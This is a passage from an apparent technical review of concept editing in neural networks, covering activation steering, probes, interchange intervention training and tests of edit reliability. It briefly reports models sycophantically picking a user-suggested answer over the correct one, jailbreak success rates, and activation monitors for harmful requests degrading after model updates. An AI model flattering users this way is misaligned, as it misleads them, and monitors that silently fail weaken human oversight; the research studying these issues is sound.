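| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At a strength of 0.75, steering worked equally well in both models, but it lowered the fine-tuned model's MT-Bench score by 1.46 points, compared with 1.86 for the original model. At 0.5, the drops were 0.20 and 0.48. KL-then-steer thus reduced the side effects without making the edits much stronger, and strong steering still hurt performance considerably.

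The abstract reports that the best method prevents 44% of jailbreaks while keeping the model almost as helpful. The closest result comes from combining KL-then-steer with separate safety fine-tuning, which lowers the jailbreak success rate from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of about a third. Safety fine-tuning and steering together reached 13.4% without KL-then-steer, so they account for the reduction. Adding KL-then-steer raised the MT-Bench score slightly, from 6.17 to 6.30.

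The fine-tuned model also handled a kind of steering vector it hadn't been trained on. Stickland and colleagues applied a vector meant to reduce sycophancy while the models answered multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests an answer. At a strength of 1, the original model chose the user's answer 41% of the time and the correct one 37% of the time. The fine-tuned model chose the user's answer 35% of the time and the correct one 41% of the time, and it scored higher on MT-Bench.

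More recent work has tried to predict side effects instead of using training to remove them. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied 67 behaviours in three open models and found that steering one often changed others. They could largely predict these effects from the unsteered model. Developers could use such forecasts to decide which edits need training like KL-then-steer and which to avoid.

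### Making an edit permanent

If a network keeps making the same mistake, correcting it separately for each input is inefficient. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces CBM-HNMU, which edits a concept model once and then trains the black-box network to match the edited model. The change affects every later input, so nobody needs to edit activations when the network is in use.

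The method first finds classes that the black box often confuses, such as two similar flowers. It then builds a small concept model that imitates the black box on those classes. A language model proposes the concepts, and CLIP scores how well they match the image features that the black box uses. A program finds the concepts that most often count against the right class or in favour of a wrong one, and sets their weights to zero.

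Finally, the black box trains on target probabilities from two sources. The edited concept model supplies the targets for the confused classes, and a frozen copy of the original network supplies the rest, to limit changes elsewhere. In one example, the network had misclassified a sword lily as a bougainvillea, partly because of the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". After the edit, the score for that concept fell from 0.11 to 0.05 and the network classified the flower correctly.

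Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations of three networks and five datasets, by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points. But in six of these combinations, accuracy also rose when Xiong and colleagues removed randomly chosen concepts, by an average of 0.3 points, compared with 0.7 when they removed the concepts identified as harmful. On a flower dataset, 26% to 45% of the images that three of the networks newly classified correctly had no connection to the edited classes. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from the additional training on validation images rather than the concept edits, as it may in fine-tuning for intervenability.

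The method's gains were fairly stable when it edited fewer than a quarter of the classes, but they shrank sharply when it edited all of them, because a simple concept model could no longer approximate the black box well.

A permanent edit can't replace the doctor's corrections. Removing "support device" as evidence for a diagnosis might fix a recurring error, but the change would apply to every patient, including any for whom the device is a useful clue. Retraining also doesn't give the network a new way to receive corrections. If it misses fluid in the next X-ray, the doctor still needs a probe and later layers that respond to her edit.

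## After training, does the probe still show what the network uses?

When a probe outputs "fluid: 0.9", the doctor learns something about what the network's representation contains, but not whether the diagnosis depends on it. Training the network to respond to edits changes that dependence and can also change the representation, so the probe's accuracy and its faithfulness (how well it shows what the network uses) can change separately.

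### When only the later layers change

Fine-tuning for intervenability freezes the early layers h, so an image has the same representation z before and after training, and a probe can extract the same information from it. The table gives the average AUROC of linear probes that predict the concepts in Laguna and colleagues' networks. The CBM predicts its concepts directly.

| Data | Untouched black box | Tuned for intervenability | Multitask | CBM |
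|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.837 |
| AwA2 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.729 | – |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.748 | 0.744 |

(The difference of 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR is presumably noise in the evaluation.)

Fine-tuning changes what g does with z. On MIMIC-CXR, corrections improved the fine-tuned network's predictions but not the original network's, although the probe was equally accurate in both. In the worked example with patient A, the weight on the probe's direction rose from 0.1 to 1.5. Her reading of 0.2 was as wrong as before, but it now had 15 times as much influence on the diagnosis.

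The probe therefore becomes a better guide to the tuned network's predictions, but we learn nothing new about the original network, as with the editable copies of the sentiment classifiers. Laguna and colleagues accurately describe their editing method as faithful to the original architecture and representations, but fine-tuning still replaces the original computation from representation to diagnosis.

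Multitask fine-tuning had nearly the opposite effect, which shows that a network can get better at encoding a concept without relying on it more. The fine-tuning raised concept AUROC on the synthetic data from 0.716 to 0.784, but corrections helped the fine-tuned network less than they helped the original. On the grids of handwritten digits, training a probe jointly with the network did not by itself change interchange accuracy.

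*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of synthetic benchmarks for concept models, contains an extreme case. On a robot classification task, ProbCBM gives almost every robot the same label, which is right 87.5% of the time. Correcting one concept per robot left ProbCBM's accuracy unchanged, while an ordinary CBM improved from 83.9% to 95.2%. When a user corrects a concept, ProbCBM inserts a vector for "present" or "absent". It learned these vectors only by matching its concept detector, so nothing in that training made them useful for classifying robots.

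### Probes that go out of date

Interchange intervention training and multitask fine-tuning also update the early layers, so a probe trained beforehand reads a representation that has since changed. If training rotates the direction for fluid by 60°, a fixed linear probe picks up only half of the original signal, and at 90° it picks up none. Edits also become less effective, because the search for z′ still moves along the old direction.

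Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes that had matched a language model were close to chance after the model trained for another 1,500 steps. The information was still there, and the probes could be repaired without concept labels. Dingeto ran the old and new versions of the model on the same inputs and fitted an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) from one set of activations to the other. This restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, while a rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

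Lighter updates do less damage to probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for properties such as harmful requests and private information on two open language models, froze the probes, and then updated the models in twelve ways. In the table, a drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 counts as large. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training small added matrices, and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits.

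| Update | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The type of concept mattered almost as much as the type of update. Probes for private information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Fine-tuning a model on the behaviour a probe monitors did not always spoil the probe. Safety training left the probes for unsafe requests fairly stable, while privacy training did the most harm to the privacy probes. Realigning the activations without labels repaired all 111 cases that Duan selected as needing repair.

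*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also finds that probes can survive retraining, here when a developer trains a base model to imitate another model. So updating the early layers doesn't always ruin a probe, but the probe may no longer work. A hospital can check this quickly because it already has a small set of labelled images, and refitting a linear probe on them takes far less time than the training itself.

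These studies measured only how well old probes read concepts. A realigned probe can recover its accuracy even if the later layers no longer use the direction it reads, so the hospital would also have to repeat its tests of edits.

### Training the probe along with the network

Refitting the probe after every update to h would keep it current, but it is expensive when each update also involves a search for z′. Training both together is simpler. Dingeto's method, RECAP, attaches linear probes to a language model during training and adds their loss to the ordinary one:

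total loss = language-modelling loss + w × probe loss.

The weight w sets how much the probes matter. The probes have to predict facts from outside the model, such as whether a certain word occurs in the text. On simple synthetic texts, the chosen facts became perfectly readable in all five runs, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

Dingeto always measured this with a fresh probe fitted after training, because a model and a probe trained jointly can adapt to each other. Using a fresh probe mattered in Pythia-160M, another small language model. With 512 words to detect, most of them rare, the joint probes reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", and a fresh probe could not detect any of the words. When Dingeto gave present and absent words equal weight in the loss, fresh probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. This raised the language-modelling loss by 0.14 to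 0.20 nats, compared with about 0.01 for 64 words.

Chest X-rays invite the same shortcut, because a fracture probe that always answers "absent" is nearly always right.

Another of Dingeto's experiments shows the risk of rewarding agreement between a representation and the probe or network that reads it. He trained the model to make its activations resemble what a second network could reconstruct from a written description of them. The activations lost information that the description didn't capture, and newly trained probes could no longer find it. The model's language-modelling performance, the usual measure, did not change and so did not reveal the loss.

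RECAP makes information readable, but Dingeto says he does not claim that the model uses it in later computation. Training the model to use it requires an objective that involves the output.

### Responding to edits by a separate route

Fine-tuning for intervenability and interchange intervention training both involve the output, but only after an edit. The network might therefore respond correctly to every edit and still make its ordinary predictions without using the concept, which is known as *bypassing* the concept. This is hard to see from intervention curves.

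Suppose the probe's reading for fluid, r, stays between 0.1 and 0.8 on real images. Another entry of z, p, is 1 if the image came from a portable scanner and 0 otherwise. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, so p is a fairly good predictor of an abnormal image. Now suppose g predicts "abnormal" whenever

p + 10 × max(0, r − 0.85) − 0.5

is above zero. (The numbers are invented.) On real images, r never reaches 0.85, so the middle term is zero and the prediction depends only on the scanner. But when the doctor sets fluid to "present", the edit raises r to 0.94. The middle term becomes 0.9, and the network predicts "abnormal" whichever scanner took the image. A similar term for very low readings could make removing fluid work too. The doctor would see a network that always responds sensibly to her, and she would wrongly conclude that it looks for fluid.

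Adding the loss on unedited images back into the objective, with β below 1, would not prevent this. That loss rewards correct predictions however the network makes them, and the network can reduce much of it by using the scanner as a clue. Adding the loss may even make bypassing easier, since g can keep its old method for ordinary images and learn a new one for edits.

At β = 1, a complete bypass seems unlikely. Half of the concepts in each training step keep the probe's own readings, so g also receives many values in the normal range and can reduce its loss by using them. The drop in unedited accuracy on the bird photographs is also weak evidence against a complete bypass, because handling edits by a separate route should not have made the network worse at ordinary images. However, the small number of photographs could also explain the drop.

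A strong response to edits is often taken as a sign that a network isn't bypassing its concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model with other routes to the answer should gain less from correct edits and lose less from wrong ones. Models that scored higher on the paper's measure of how cleanly they represent concepts did respond more to both kinds of edit. The paper calls this "responsiveness" and warns against treating it as a direct measurement of leakage. That caution matters even more for a network trained on edits, because its training rewards a strong response.

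Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, show that ordinary accuracy reveals little about how a network reaches its answers. They trained image networks on sets of three coloured digits in which the ink's hue tracked the size of the digit. After 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from those based on shape 26% of the time. A rule based on hue would differ equally often, which suggests that the networks had learned to use hue. More images of the same kind could not have shown which rule the networks used, since both rules give the same answers on all of them.

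The method starts with a list of candidate causal models that all fit the ordinary data. It repeatedly picks an edit on which the candidates disagree, runs it, and discards those that predicted the wrong result. When no permitted edit can separate the remaining candidates, it certifies that they all match the network on every permitted edit. The process took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

The certificate is valid only if one of the original candidates was right. Khanzadeh and colleagues also tested networks that bypass a unit that every candidate relies on. On these networks, the procedure could finish normally and issue an invalid certificate with no sign of a problem. Running twenty more random edits refuted 69% of the certificates that covered edits to the bypassed unit. This check is useful for so few extra edits, but it left nearly a third of those certificates unrefuted.

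### Strict interchange intervention training

Ordinary IIT tests only the parts of the network the researcher has assigned to a variable. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement between a network and a causal model under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

*InterpBench* gives the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2. One solution has three nodes, A = 3x, B = x and C = −x, and adds them to a constant of 2. Suppose the researcher has assigned the variable to A. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 4, swapping A gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, which is the right answer for an input of 4. Every swap of A works, so the IIT loss is zero. But swapping B gives 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8, when the answer should have stayed at 5. B influences the output even though the causal model has no role for it.

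Strict IIT adds a loss for such cases. In each step, the program also picks a part of the network with no assigned variable, replaces its activations with those from the source, and compares the output with the correct answer for the *base* input:

strictness loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of loss( correct answer for b, N(b, s, unassigned part) ).

In the scanner example, swapping p between a portable and a fixed scanner would change the diagnosis. If p has no assigned variable, the strictness loss penalises that change and so discourages the bypass.

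*InterpBench* trained small transformers with both versions of IIT on 16 simple algorithmic tasks. All the networks reached 100% interchange accuracy, so the usual measure did not distinguish the two methods. Swapping unassigned parts often changed the answer with ordinary IIT, whereas with strict IIT the median effect of such a swap was zero on every task. The largest effect for any single part under strict IIT was a changed answer in 9% of cases, and on all but one task it was at most 4%. The paper compares the methods only in plots, so there is no single number for the improvement.

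In one robustness test, replacing an unassigned part's activations with their average had almost no effect, but replacing them with zeros sometimes changed the network's answer. On one task, zeroing the median unassigned part changed the answer in 75% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that their networks may therefore not entirely follow the intended algorithms, but note that zeroing activations is widely considered an unreliable test. Strict IIT allows an unassigned part to contribute a constant amount, and zeroing the part removes that constant. The training also covers only inputs from the task, so an unassigned part could become active on unfamiliar inputs.

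On average, the new loss worked best at half the weight of the other two losses. Lowering its weight left unassigned parts with more influence, while raising it reduced interchange accuracy.

A hospital would face a bigger problem, because strict IIT assumes that the causal model includes everything that should affect the answer. If the network has learned to recognise a sign of disease that isn't among the thirteen X-ray concepts, the strictness loss would train it to ignore that sign, just as it would train it to ignore the scanner. On the synthetic data with incomplete concepts, black boxes beat CBMs because they could use information outside the listed concepts, and strict IIT would lose much of that advantage.

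It may be better to settle for a weaker form of faithfulness, in which the diagnosis depends on the concepts the probe reports but may also depend on other things. The doctor could then trust that "fluid: 0.9" affects the prediction, without assuming that the listed concepts fully explain it.

### Can a flexible map make any network look faithful?

Sutter and colleagues proved that a nonlinear map can align any network with any algorithm, so interchange accuracy may show nothing about what a network uses.

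The proof depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that different inputs always produce different representations at every layer, so that a representation identifies its input. The other is that at every layer, some representation produces each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then work out from the two representations which inputs are involved, look up the answer the algorithm would give, and return a representation that produces it. The map does the work that the researcher attributes to the network. (The proof also assumes that the inputs are countable, that the network has enough parts to match the algorithm's steps, and that it solves the task.)

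Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. On the matching-pairs task, a nonlinear map reached over 80% interchange accuracy on small networks with random weights. In the language model Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

In their experiments, the task was to work out which of two people receives something. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, because it had learned about particular names rather than a general variable. Linear maps did not score highly on untrained models, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. So restricting the map to be linear, and testing it on values absent from its training, removes much of the problem, but not all of it. A linear map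 sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that it too had learned part of the task.

Whether the restriction is justified depends on how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. A linear search could miss such variables. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view but say they can't justify it formally.

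IIT avoids the problem of flexible maps by keeping its alignment fixed. Concept probes are also less prone to this problem than learned alignments, because researchers fit them to concept labels and never to the outputs that follow an edit. A nonlinear probe could still pick up a complicated pattern that the network ignores, so a linear probe is probably the safer choice for judging what the network relies on. For corrections, there is a reason to use nonlinear probes, because Laguna and colleagues found that they make edits more effective.

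### Edited states that no input produces

In the scanner example, the deception worked because edits pushed the probe's reading outside its natural range. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such states *divergent* and shows that even swaps between real inputs create them. Suppose the representations of one class fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the point at the far right with the second coordinate of the point at the very top gives a point 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. In tests on real networks, distributed alignment search and two other common editing methods all produced divergent states.

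Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. It is misleading if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They built a small example network with three hidden units. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, inputs of class B activate none, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B inputs changes the prediction to A, as intended, but only because it activates the third unit. In an extended version of the network, the same edit gives A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, so a test that covered only the contexts where it gives A would miss the problem.

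Grant and colleagues propose adding a loss that keeps edited states close to natural ones. For each swap, they collect real inputs that have the values the edited state should have, average their representations, and penalise the distance between that average and the edited state. With a small weight on this loss, distributed alignment search in a language model with 7 billion parameters produced less divergent states and kept its interchange accuracy. On synthetic data, a version restricted to the directions assigned to variables cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions it found also worked better on classes not used in the search. The researchers stress that smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and they still have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless.

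They applied the loss only to frozen networks. Training changes the problem somewhat, because IIT deliberately creates combinations that no input produces, as in the AND network, and trains the network to handle them correctly. Its edits can therefore be reliable even when they are divergent. But the further the training edits are from natural states, the less the network's response to those edits shows about its ordinary predictions.

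Fine-tuning for intervenability could use the same idea. Its search keeps z′ close to the original z, but this may be the wrong target for a large correction. If the doctor marks fluid as present, the edited representation should resemble those of other patients with fluid. A term that pulls z′ towards their average would encourage this, and would make it harder for a network to treat edits differently from real images.

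## How should the reliability of concept edits be tested?

A rising intervention curve, like those of Laguna and colleagues' tuned networks, shows that a network predicts better once someone gives it the true concept values, but not why. The true values are themselves evidence about the target, so a network could use them to predict better without using the image at all.

### How much a correction gives away

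Suppose a dataset has eight bird species and three yes/no attributes, and each species has a different combination of the three. A network ignores the photograph and picks at random among the species that match the attributes corrected so far. It is right 12.5% of the time with no corrections, 25% with one, 50% with two and 100% with three. Its accuracy curve looks excellent even though the network only looks up which species match the corrections.

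The animal and bird datasets come close to this because each species has a single set of concept labels, as *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out. In principle, eight well-chosen yes/no answers are enough to tell 200 species apart, so correcting every concept can nearly identify the species.

Species-level labels can also be wrong about a particular photograph. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compared them with what annotators saw in each bird photograph, and the two disagreed on about one in five image–concept pairs. A probe that reported only what was visible would match the species-level labels about 82% of the time, so a much higher concept accuracy must come partly from recognising the species. Koh and colleagues avoided some unrealistic corrections by changing a bird concept only if it was visible in the photograph.

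An intervention curve needs a baseline, such as a classifier that receives the same true concept values and no image, because a doctor's findings should themselves carry information about the diagnosis. If that classifier does as well as the edited network, the network adds nothing beyond the concepts.

Researchers could also swap the corrected values between images with the same target label. The values would still carry the same information about the label but would no longer be specific to the image. If the swapped corrections improve predictions as much as the original ones, the network is probably using them only as clues to the label. Swapping would change nothing on the bird photographs, because images of the same species already share their values. On X-rays, it would give one patient's findings to another patient whose X-ray is also abnormal.

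### Shuffling the concepts

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether edits have to change the right concepts. Their network compares images with class names through a layer of named concept scores. For each test image, they raised the scores of the concepts labelled as present. As a control, they raised the same number of scores but randomly permuted which label went with which score.

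| Data | Accuracy, no edit | Matching edit | Permuted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.74% | 87.06% | 81.08% |
| Bird photographs | 76.46% | 83.16% | 53.54% |

The improvement depends on raising the right scores, since edits of the same size to the wrong ones made predictions worse. But this control doesn't rule out that the edits revealed the correct class. To label the training images, Shi and colleagues asked an object detector only about concepts that a language model had listed for the image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, every matching edit raised only the scores of concepts on the correct class's list.

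### When partial corrections do harm

Leakage is one reason a true correction can make a prediction worse, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. When the listed concepts don't cover everything relevant to the task, a model often needs leaked information to be both accurate and responsive to corrections. The evidence that leakage makes models harder to interpret is also often inconclusive.

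The defence relies on two conditions. *Sufficiency* means that the information bypassing the concepts includes everything about the target that the concepts lack. *Localisation* means that each concept's information about the target stays in that concept's own part of the representation. Verghese and colleagues proved that corrections can be arbitrarily harmful even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

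For example, suppose an X-ray is abnormal exactly when there is fluid, and a network misreads fluid in a tenth of patients. A flag outside the concepts marks those patients, and the later layers reverse the fluid reading whenever the flag is on, so every unedited diagnosis is right. When the doctor corrects a misread patient, the later layers reverse her correction and the diagnosis becomes wrong. Both conditions hold, provided the flag is equally common in patients with and without fluid.

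Verghese and colleagues first measured such harm on simulated data with five labelled concepts and up to fifteen unlabelled ones. They tried every order of correcting the five labelled concepts. When the model had not been trained on corrections, 84% of the orders raised the average loss at some point above its level with no corrections. Full corrections tended to do more harm when the unlabelled concepts were more important.

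To reduce harm along the way, they introduced a *monotonic penalty*:

penalty = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

At each training step, a program corrects a random set of concepts, then corrects one more and penalises any resulting increase in loss. The gradient doesn't pass through the concept predictions, so the network can't reduce the penalty by making those predictions less accurate.

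The experiment on bird photographs used networks trained on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and tested 512 random orders of correction. Training on the loss after a full correction reduced the harm from correcting all 50 concepts from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so full corrections helped on average. But 91.2% of the orders still included a harmful point. Adding the monotonic penalty lowered this to 51.4%, while accuracy without corrections barely changed, from 78.21% to 78.11%.

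These percentages overstate the problem, because an order counts as harmful if it causes even a negligible rise in average loss. The largest harm along the way averaged only 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it.

### Lower harm can mean less help

Like intervenability, harm can improve just because the unedited predictions get worse. It also falls if a network responds less to every correction.

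Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore separate the corrections that raise the loss from those that lower it:

corrected loss = starting loss + harm − useful gain.

Harm here is the average increase in loss, counting decreases as zero, and useful gain is the average decrease, counting increases as zero. Choosing between networks by harm alone can favor the one with the higher final loss. Suppose two networks both start with a loss of 0.50. One has a harm of 0.04 and a useful gain of 0.14, so it ends at 0.40. The other has a harm of only 0.01 but a useful gain of 0.05, so it ends at 0.46.

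Lai and colleagues found this pattern in breast ultrasound, where networks predict whether a lesion is malignant and experts label six features, such as its shape and margin. They trained networks on either the average loss or the worst loss over the possible corrections of each image. They trained on every combination of three image collections and tested on each collection separately, which gave 21 comparisons from 336 trained networks. To compare only the responses, they added each network's responses to the same starting predictions, which came from the network trained on the average loss.

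In all 21 comparisons, worst-case training lowered harm but lowered useful gain by more, so the corrected loss rose. The table shows the three comparisons in which training and test images came from the same collection.

| Collection | Fall in harm | Fall in useful gain | Rise in corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hospital images | 0.0081 | 0.0173 | 0.0092 |
| BUSI647 | 0.0202 | 0.0390 | 0.0188 |
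| BUS-BRA | 0.0390 | 0.0731 | 0.0340 |

In another test, the experts' labels replaced two features per case. Choosing the network with less harm instead of the one with the lower corrected loss reduced the share of all cases that corrections fixed by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points.

The 21 comparisons share images and networks, so they are not 21 independent confirmations. The concept predictions were poor, and on BUS-BRA they were less accurate for every feature than always guessing the most common value. On both public collections, worst-case training did no clear net harm among cases where the network already predicted more than two-thirds of the features correctly. In a separate test on 146 new patients, the effect was in the same direction as the main result, but its confidence interval included zero.

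Lai and colleagues also retested the monotonic penalty on birds. The penalty again made harmful orders less common, but the loss was higher on all 80 concept lists before, during and after correction. After recalibration, the largest harm fell by 0.0039, but the average loss during correction rose by 0.0047, almost entirely because the unedited predictions were worse. When they froze the starting predictions, the penalised response kept only 8.5% of the harm from single corrections and 9.3% of the useful gain.

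The penalty mostly made the network respond less. Multiplying an unpenalised network's responses by a single number, typically 0.13, reduced the largest harm as much as the penalty did and gave a lower loss. A much weaker penalty offered a better tradeoff because it achieved 10% to 28% of the harm reduction without increasing loss during correction.

### Does training on corrections make them more useful?

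In IntCEM's original tests, corrections helped it more than they helped an ordinary concept embedding model. Those tests measured each network from its own starting point. Lai and colleagues trained 24 networks of each kind on BUS-BRA. They rescaled the networks' responses so that both kinds of network caused the same harm on separate calibration data, then added those responses to the same starting predictions.

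IntCEM's loss after corrections was 0.043 higher than the ordinary model's when both started from the ordinary model's predictions, and 0.049 lower when both started from IntCEM's. On the bird photographs, the differences had the same signs but were negligible. Lai and colleagues conclude that their main comparison gives no evidence that training on corrections widens the range of useful corrections from a fixed starting point.

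Such training may still be useful. Each network's responses worked best from its own starting predictions, as expected if it learned the two together. When each network used its own starting predictions on BUS-BRA, IntCEM's loss after correction was 0.314 lower, but 0.300 of that difference existed before any correction. The selected versions of IntCEM had also trained for longer (a median of about 52 epochs, compared with 19), which might explain part of their advantage before correction.

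### Did the edit change the right concept?

If a prediction is wrong after an edit, the cause may be the edit or the later layers. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, by Canby, Davies and colleagues, checks the edit alone. They train a second set of probes, called *validation probes*, on separate data and use them to read the representation before and after the edit.

From these readings, they calculate completeness for the edited concept and selectivity for each of the others:

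completeness = 1 − distance(reading after the edit, requested value)

selectivity = 1 − distance(reading after, reading before) / largest possible distance.

For a yes/no concept, the distance is the difference between the two probabilities. If the doctor sets fluid to "present" and the validation probe for fluid then reads 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the reading for a support device moves from 0.2 to 0.4, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, here 0.82. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, so its reliability is low.

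Canby and colleagues tested six editing methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the model chooses between "lock" and "locks". The target concept was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural. The other concept was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"), which should stay the same. The table gives the last-layer results for each method at its most reliable strength.

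| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit to the opposite value (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient search through a nonlinear probe (three methods) | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Deleting the concept (two methods) | 0.30–0.33 | 0.78 | 0.43–0.46 |

Making an edit stronger generally raised completeness at first, but eventually lowered selectivity. Gradient search, the method most similar to the search for z′, was the most reliable in the first nine layers, and the linear edit was the most reliable in the last three. More reliable edits also tended to affect BERT's answers more.

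Fine-tuning for intervenability cannot change either score, because it alters neither the original representation nor the search for z′. A hospital that finds its edits are incomplete or unselective should therefore change the layer, the probe or λ before it retrains g. Interpreting selectivity also takes some judgement, since lung opacity should sometimes change when a doctor edits the concepts to add pneumonia.

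In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) used the same measures to test edits that don't need a probe. Their method changes the activations to make one next word more likely and another less likely. They report higher reliability than earlier methods on two language models. But, as with distributed alignment search, a changed output is no evidence that the model normally uses the concept.

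### Benchmarks with a known answer

With real data, researchers rarely know how a prediction should depend on each concept. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by generating images of robots whose type depends on their body parts through a known rule. The benchmark also simulates different users. The table shows the accuracy of a standard CBM that has labels for all seven relevant concepts.

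| Who makes the corrections | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect user | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| An expert who is right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| A language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

With the fallible expert, making one correction helped more than making seven. The program queries the most useful concepts first, so later answers add less information but are just as likely to be wrong. The language model was also right about 80% of the time, but its errors were concentrated on whether the robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

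Another test rounds each predicted probability to 0 or 1, so that 0.7 becomes 1. Rounding adds no new information, yet when another AI model had chosen or labelled the concepts, it reduced accuracy by about as much as supplying the true values did. The models had been relying on information in the exact probabilities, which any edit erased.

Testing accuracy only on unedited predictions can miss that edits have become less effective. Under the true rule, knees are evidence against one robot type, but the CBM could barely detect knees. Preventing it from using them as evidence against that type therefore made its unedited predictions more accurate. However, correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one or two points, instead of about eight.

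Correcting the listed concepts can't supply one that isn't on the list. In one version, 40% of the test robots had types of feet that were missing from both the training data and the concept list. With every listed concept corrected, the CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

Synthetic robots would also make it easy to test counterfactual edits. A researcher could change a robot's feet in the representation, compute the right answer from the rule, and generate an image of the changed robot for comparison. The main limitation is that these tasks are simpler than real ones, so the benchmarks are more useful for explaining failures than for predicting performance in a hospital.

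### Five edits to test

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a user if both reach the same result from the same inputs. By this definition, the doctor should be able to predict what the network will do when she changes a finding. Testing every combination of findings is impractical, since thirteen yes/no concepts have 8,192 combinations, but five kinds of edit cover the main ways a network can go wrong.

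| Edit | What a reliable network should do | Objectives that train for it |
|---|---|---|
| A true correction | Predict the target better on average, even if the user corrects only some of the errors | Fine-tuning for intervenability; IntCEM; the monotonic penalty, for harmful steps |
| A counterfactual edit | Give the answer that follows from the new value | IIT; the swap loss of causal proxy models |
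| An edit to the value already predicted | Barely change its prediction if the probe was already confident | IIT, when base and source share the value |
| An edit to an irrelevant concept | Keep its prediction | IIT, if the causal model gives the concept no effect |
| A mistaken correction | Follow the user only as far as her reliability and the image justify | CCW-Net's necessity loss, for concepts wrongly added |

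For true corrections, researchers should report the starting loss, harm and useful gain separately, alongside the results of the baseline that sees only the concepts. They should also correct as many concepts as users realistically would. For counterfactual edits, interchange accuracy is a suitable score only if users will also edit by swapping activations. If the hospital's software searches for z′, the test should search for it too.

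The third test should round the probe's readings to 0 or 1, because requesting its exact readings leaves z unchanged, so the network passes automatically. It is useful in the fourth test to compare the edit with a step of the same length in a random direction. If the random step changes the diagnosis as much as the edit does, the network is probably reacting to the disturbance rather than the concept.

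A network can't fully satisfy both the second test and the fifth. If the doctor sets fluid to "present" for a clear lung, the edit is the same whether she is asking "what if?" or has misread the image. A network trained with the necessity loss learns to ignore the edit in both cases, while one trained with IIT learns to follow it.

The software could resolve this by asking which she means. For a "what if" question, it would request a value of 1. For a correction, it could combine her answer with the probe's reading. Suppose the probe gives fluid a probability of 5%, the doctor is right 80% of the time, and her errors are independent of the probe's. The probability of fluid after she reports it is then

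0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.17,

so the software would request 0.17 instead of 1. If the probe had been undecided at 50%, it would request 0.80.
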